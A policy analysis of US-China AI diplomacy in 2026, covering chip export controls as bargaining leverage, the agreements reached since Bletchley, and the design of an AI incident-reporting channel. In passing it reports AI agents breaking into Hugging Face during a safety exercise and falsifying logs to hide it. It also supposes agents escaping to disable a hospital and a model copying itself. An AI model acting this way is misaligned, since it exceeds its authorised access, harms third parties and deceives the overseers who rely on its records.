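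Chip controls rely on companies to investigate their customers. A supplier with staff and property in China might still refuse a forbidden sale, because losing access to American technology would be worse than Chinese retaliation, but it could become less willing to question its customers closely. Another of the decrees lets the authorities stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they violate Chinese rules on exports or technology transfer. An AI agreement would therefore need to exempt anyone who gives technical information to inspectors.

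### What has persuaded Washington to lift controls

A threat to withhold chips can make China comply only if the penalty follows a breach and ends when China complies again. The controls of October 2022 meet neither condition, because the two governments had no shared AI safety rule for China to break and the controls do not specify what China could do to have them lifted.

The United States has relaxed several newer controls, but for other reasons:

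| What Washington relaxed | What it received |
|---|---|
| Controls on chip design software, July 2025 | Faster Chinese approval of rare earth exports |
| Licence refusals for the H20, summer 2025 | A promised 15 per cent of the revenue from sales in China |
| The affiliates rule, November 2025 | Suspension of China's October controls |
| Presumed refusal of the H200, January 2026 | A promised 25 per cent share of the proceeds, plus conditions on supply and security |

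The revenue deal of August 2025 allowed Nvidia and AMD to resume sales of weaker AI chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Bessent called it a "beta test" that the government could extend to other industries, and said the money would help pay down the national debt, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia, AMD China revenue deal could be model for others, says Bessent* (2025). This was an odd way to handle a security risk, because the payment does not make a chip that could help the Chinese army less dangerous. The deal was also legally doubtful, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

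The deal gave Beijing evidence that Washington would allow sales of a restricted chip if it liked the terms. That makes a bargain over safety seem at least possible. But the condition applied to the companies, not to the Chinese government, so China could not have kept the supply open by behaving well.

The controls on design software are a better precedent. Washington imposed them in late May 2025, when it believed that China was delaying rare earth exports it had promised to allow, and lifted them by early July, once China had agreed to speed up its approvals. The controls were also new and narrow, and few people in Washington had come to regard them as permanent.

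Restrictions can take much longer to lift once they have become law. In 1974 Congress denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. President Clinton found in 1994 that Russia fully complied, yet Congress did not remove the restriction until 2012. Yearly reviews let Russia trade on normal terms in the meantime, so the delay did little economic harm, but a government deciding whether to comply would notice that it lasted 18 years.

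Libya got relief sooner, with the United States lifting most sanctions in 2004, the year after Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. In 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons. China is too strong to fear a similar intervention, but it might worry that Washington would accept its concessions on AI and then find another reason to restrict chip exports.

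### Who could promise relief to Beijing?

There seems to be no public record of the United States offering to relax a chip control in return for an AI safety commitment. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that American officials say export controls are not up for negotiation. Daniel Remler of CNAS told the newspaper that Chinese officials would certainly bring up the controls anyway, because they are the main obstacle to China's progress in AI. Officials could have discussed an exchange in private, but Washington could easily withdraw an unannounced offer.

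A Chinese negotiator would also have trouble knowing whose promise to believe. Bessent, who leads the AI talks with He Lifeng, spent months pushing for tougher action on chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department issues the licences, favoured lighter restrictions. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that in November Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. Trump told reporters that there were two views, one of them that "you don't want to insult China", and that neither was right or wrong.

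Bessent won just before the trip to Shenzhen, when BIS released the remote access rule that his department and the National Security Council had written. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau. Bessent's influence over the rule could make a bargain easier, because he negotiates on AI safety and has shown that he can change the chip controls. But it also shows that Beijing could not rely on an assurance from Commerce alone.

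After the trip, Bessent said the proper restrictions were in place. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) took this to mean that he wanted no more. A promise of no new controls might be worth a lot to China, but Bessent asked for nothing in return and made no formal commitment. Two weeks later, the Chip Security Act had cleared the last obstacle to being added to the defence bill. As Congress writes more controls into law, the president can lift fewer of them on his own.

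Companies can also undo relief that the government has granted. In November Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" the H200 to China, although Washington still allowed some sales. Nvidia may change its position, but for now a Chinese company could win Washington's approval and still not get the chips.

A formal offer could deal with some of this. The Busan truce suspends restrictions until a stated date, which lets either government restore them quickly, and a safety agreement could suspend a chip control in the same way. Two months would be too short, because companies plan data centres years ahead and Beijing would not give up much for permission that might expire before one was finished. A longer suspension that continued unless inspectors reported a breach would be worth more.

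### Whether pressure drives out cooperation

Chip controls could do more harm than good if they made China unwilling to discuss safety. The clearest warning came in July 2024, when China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round, the previous November. China evidently did not consider the shared danger of nuclear war a reason to keep the talks separate from other disputes.

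The dispute was over Taiwan, however, which matters more to Beijing than chips, and the break did not end all nuclear cooperation. Four months later Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China had also suspended climate talks in August 2022 over US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, then resumed them that November. These interruptions did lasting harm mainly to work that needed regular meetings, as mutual inspections would.

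The controls can also damage trust between researchers, as Zilan Qian argues in "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'". Some American researchers assume that Chinese colleagues will support the controls, or even help with work on them, because everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe. That assumption can make AI safety look to Chinese scientists like another name for keeping China behind. Scientists who see it that way may become less willing to share their findings or to argue for foreign safety practices at home.

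In *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, the blogger siliconranch replies that the controls reduce the number of groups that can build dangerous systems, which lowers the risk even if the people left out resent it. According to the post, the researchers forget that somebody has to decide who keeps the chips, and that Chinese colleagues will naturally object when America keeps them. The post compares combining controls with safety cooperation to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons while cooperating on the safety of power stations. It adds that different organisations can do the two jobs, so a Chinese laboratory need not discuss safety with the people who design the controls.

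This argument is strongest for a technology that only careful governments possess. Limiting chips does not make the remaining developers careful, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American. The nuclear comparison also leaves out that states received a promise of help with civilian nuclear energy in return for giving up the right to nuclear weapons. The chip controls include no promise to China in return for its restraint.

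Events in 2026 give some support to the view that controls and safety talks can coexist. In September, Pao (2026) reported in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* that a dispute over the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker had made the planned talks less certain. The talks still went ahead. The remote access rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and their meeting still produced an understanding on human control of military AI.

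The two leaders had many other reasons to meet, including tariffs, farm goods and Taiwan, so their meeting is weak evidence that the rule did no harm. Nobody knows what Xi might have offered without the rule. The measures under discussion also required little of either country. China could accept a hotline while resenting the controls, but letting American inspectors into its data centres would be much harder if it thought the inspectors were looking for new chokepoints.

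Siliconranch concedes that stopping Chinese companies from developing leading models hampers cooperation unnecessarily, because the post judges current models well below a dangerous level. That judgement looks doubtful after the attack on Hugging Face. The post suggests selling China no chips but giving its companies broad access to rented ones, with monitoring for dangerous work. Beijing would probably find this condescending, as the post admits, but Chinese companies could keep developing AI while Washington kept the ability to cut them off. The November rule instead restricts rented computing and leaves open the possibility of H200 sales.

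## What the United States and China have agreed on AI so far

Since 2023 the United States and China have reached a few understandings on AI. As far as outsiders know, neither government offered or withheld chips to get them, so they are a fair test of what the two countries will agree to out of shared interest alone.

| Meeting | What they agreed | Do the two governments' accounts match? | Deadline |
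|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Advanced AI could do catastrophic harm | Yes, in a joint text with other states | Meet again in 2024 |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing specific | Partly: each added its own complaint | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Yes | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold a government dialogue on AI | Only Beijing announced it formally | None |
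| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Almost | Next exchange by November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should be involved in major military decisions, according to Bessent | No | None |

None of the six provides for verification or a penalty. Only the Bletchley Declaration defines its main term.

### From Bletchley to Lima

The British government invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable AI models had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". They called these models "frontier AI" and defined them as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, so the models covered change as the technology improves. The signatories promised to study the risks together but let each country choose its own rules.

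The United States and China have not always both signed even declarations this mild. China took part in the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement. In February 2025, China signed the declaration of the Paris summit, but the United States refused to.

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco two weeks after Bletchley and agreed to hold official talks on AI. Officials held the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who now argues for denying China chips, was one of the two American chairs, according to the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs (2024). The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no projects.

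The foreign ministry's North America department led China's delegation, with technical agencies in support. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship. If so, Beijing may value holding such talks more than their results, and could suspend them to protest an unrelated issue.

Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024) reported that Beijing's account of a visit by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan that August pointed to a second round of talks. That round never took place. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of American administration, mainly because of how it was staffed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

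The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is the clearest agreement on AI between the two governments, and both published it in nearly the same words. It required very little, since the United States had already adopted the same rule in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The statement calls for human control only over the decision to use a nuclear weapon. It still allows software to detect an attack, analyse it and recommend a response, so a false alarm could mislead the humans who decide.

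### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and $17 billion a year of farm goods, but does not mention AI.

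Trump and Bessent confirmed the talks only in interviews. Asked about guardrails on Fox News, Trump said he wanted some but that they were hard to propose to a competitor. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. The administration evidently wanted the talks but did not consider them an achievement worth publicizing.

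By September both governments had produced written statements on AI, with wording similar enough to suggest that officials negotiated it together. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives the American version, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

| | White House | Chinese government |
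|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agree on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

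The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is odd but does no practical harm. A larger problem is that neither text defines "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

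The only deadline was for the next exchange. Both governments can claim to have met it because Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither seems to have published an account of a separate meeting of officials.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described the understanding on military AI to CNBC in two slightly different ways, both quoted by The Straits Times. He first said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require human involvement even when a drone chooses a single target, while the second would allow a commander to approve an attack and leave every later choice to software.

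According to the Chinese account reported by Global Times, Xi said the two countries should strengthen coordination on AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This was Xi's proposal and not a joint agreement, and it does not mention military decisions. The Chinese foreign ministry also recorded Trump calling for cooperation on super intelligence but described no agreed safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

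The accounts do not contradict each other, and Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately. But China has not publicly accepted the commitment he described, so it could later deny having made it.

Bessent also used weaker wording than the leaders did in Lima. They affirmed human control, while he spoke of human involvement, which could mean little more than an officer pressing a button when a program recommends it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's advice. Those commanders would still be involved, but might not really be making the decisions.

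Trump and Xi could have put the point in writing that day, when they and Putin signed a four-point declaration on reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) contains nothing on AI. At a summit in Spain in February, the United States and China had also declined to sign a non-binding declaration affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons.

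Trump said that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). On the same trip, he told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that might control or stifle the technology. That position is compatible with a bilateral hotline, but not with a treaty run by an international agency or with the leading role that China wants for the United Nations.

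### How the agent attacks led to an incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue in May, before the attack on Hugging Face. Bessent was worried at the time about how quickly models such as Anthropic's Mythos were improving and who might get hold of them.

The danger from AI models came to include the actions of AI agents themselves, as well as misuse by criminals. In July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

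Economic officials from the two countries met in New York before the September summit and discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The incident channel followed within days. The timing suggests that the attacks prompted it, though the two governments may have planned something similar anyway.

Neither known victim was Chinese. If one had been, Beijing might have suspected a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche raised this risk in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, describes the risk in nearly the same way.

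### What the channel needs to work

If AI agents being tested by an American company escaped and shut down a hospital's computers in Chengdu, the US government could warn Beijing only if it knew about the escape, so the company would need to have a duty to report it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need domestic reporting systems for major AI companies before they could run a channel between them.

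American officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, which would include the hospital. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is any unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to websites or other internet resources in either country. Washington would then also report agents that entered a Chinese company's network and left without damaging anything. These reports would give earlier warning, but there could be so many that officials stopped reading them carefully.

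Nuclear power offers a precedent for the reporting threshold. In April 1986, Swedish monitors detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. Five months later, states adopted a convention that requires them to report any nuclear accident whose fallout could threaten safety in another country. A similar rule for AI would cover the hospital but not a model that copied itself inside its developer's own network, even though the latter might be the more important warning about loss of control.

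Someone also has to receive the message. In mid-November the two governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to sources cited by VOA. Bessent and He Lifeng, the economic officials who discussed the channel in September, could calm a dispute but could not judge from network logs whether an attack was continuing. Triolo therefore suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both presidents quickly.

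Even when the two governments have a direct phone line, either can refuse a call. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Finally, the warning should reveal only what is necessary. In the hospital case, American officials could send the times of the intrusion, the internet addresses the agents used and instructions for blocking them. The hospital could check most of this against its own records. The notice would not have to describe the model's abilities or explain how it escaped. But since the agents in July tried to falsify logs, a company's first account may be wrong. Officials would need to be able to correct it without the other side assuming they had lied.

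In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a permanent body that would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The reviews could matter most for trust, because by then investigators might know whether the first warning was honest.

They base the design on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They think such dialogues can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. The maritime talks have lasted, but China cancelled them in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. An AI channel would be most useful during such a crisis, so the two governments would do well to separate emergency warnings from the regular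 meetings.

### What each state already requires of its own companies

China regulates AI services heavily for its own reasons. Since August 2023, a company whose public chatbot could influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. These rules help the Communist Party control information, and they largely exempt models not offered to the public. Separate rules on cyber incidents, in force since November 2025, require most network operators to report a serious incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour.

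The US federal government relies mostly on cooperation from AI companies. In May Bessent said that everything the companies had done with the government on safety was voluntary, and that he did not want to stifle innovation. California passed its own law, partly because Congress had not acted. Since January 2026 it has required developers of the largest models to publish their safety plans. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

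California's law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. OpenAI would not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face as such an incident. Chinese officials might therefore learn of a serious intrusion within hours, while American officials might learn of one only if a company chose to tell them. In this respect, the United States is less prepared than China to keep the agreement on incidents, though China might still not share what it learned.

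These domestic rules are good evidence that governments will regulate AI without foreign pressure. An agreement on incident reports, or on some testing of public services, would require fairly small changes in either country. But neither country limits how much computing power a company may use to train a model. Out of self-interest, both have so far regulated the products and accidents of AI companies, but not the pace of their research.

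### First steps, or the most the relationship will bear?

Chris McGuire, who has called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the present relationship allows. According to VOA, he told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

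Chan likewise thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He adds that Trump is more willing to approve talks because he is confident in the American lead. If so, a narrower lead could make Washington less cooperative, even if it made a limit on both countries look fairer to Beijing.

China's conduct on nuclear weapons supports McGuire's argument. In Shenzhen the three presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and China still refuses three-way talks on reducing arsenals because its own is much smaller. It could object to a limit on training compute for the same reason. China stopped nuclear testing while it was far behind, but only after a final series of tests. AI development has no obvious equivalent of a final test that would leave a developer satisfied with what it had.

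Those who see the recent agreements as first steps can point to the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly they communicated. Within two months they agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and nine years later they agreed to limit long-range missiles. Brookings researchers argue for a similar order in AI, where red lines and limits on releasing models would come only after a gradual process had restored some trust. They would keep export controls out of these talks.

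But the hotline did not bring about the missile limits. By 1972 each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. The United States and China have no comparable way to count training runs. More meetings could help them develop one, so the dialogue is worth continuing even if McGuire is right about what it can achieve now.

Progress since 2023 has also been uneven. The two presidents have discussed AI at all three of their meetings this year, far more often than before, and in September they agreed to create two lasting arrangements. But the Lima statement of 2024 is more precise than anything agreed in 2026. Much also depends on the two men. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's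 term ends in January 2029, and the Geneva talks did not continue beyond the previous president's term.

Keeping such easy promises would be little evidence of whether either state would keep one that required sacrifices. If neither government reported an incident through the channel for a year, there might have been no serious incidents, or both governments might have hidden them.

A warning would be more informative if sending it harmed the sender. China might report a laboratory accident that no foreigner could have detected. The United States might tell Beijing, before anyone there had noticed, that an unreleased American model had entered a Chinese network. Either government would be accepting embarrassment, and perhaps exposing a secret, to keep its word. That is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a more powerful model, but it would be the first evidence that either government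 would keep its word to its own disadvantage.

As of early December, neither government has announced an AI agreement for the coming G20 summit in Miami. At their meeting there, Trump and Xi could define what counts as an incident, name the offices that will respond on the channel, and agree on one sentence about military decisions and publish it. None of this would require either country to slow its AI development, so failing to do even this much would support McGuire's view.
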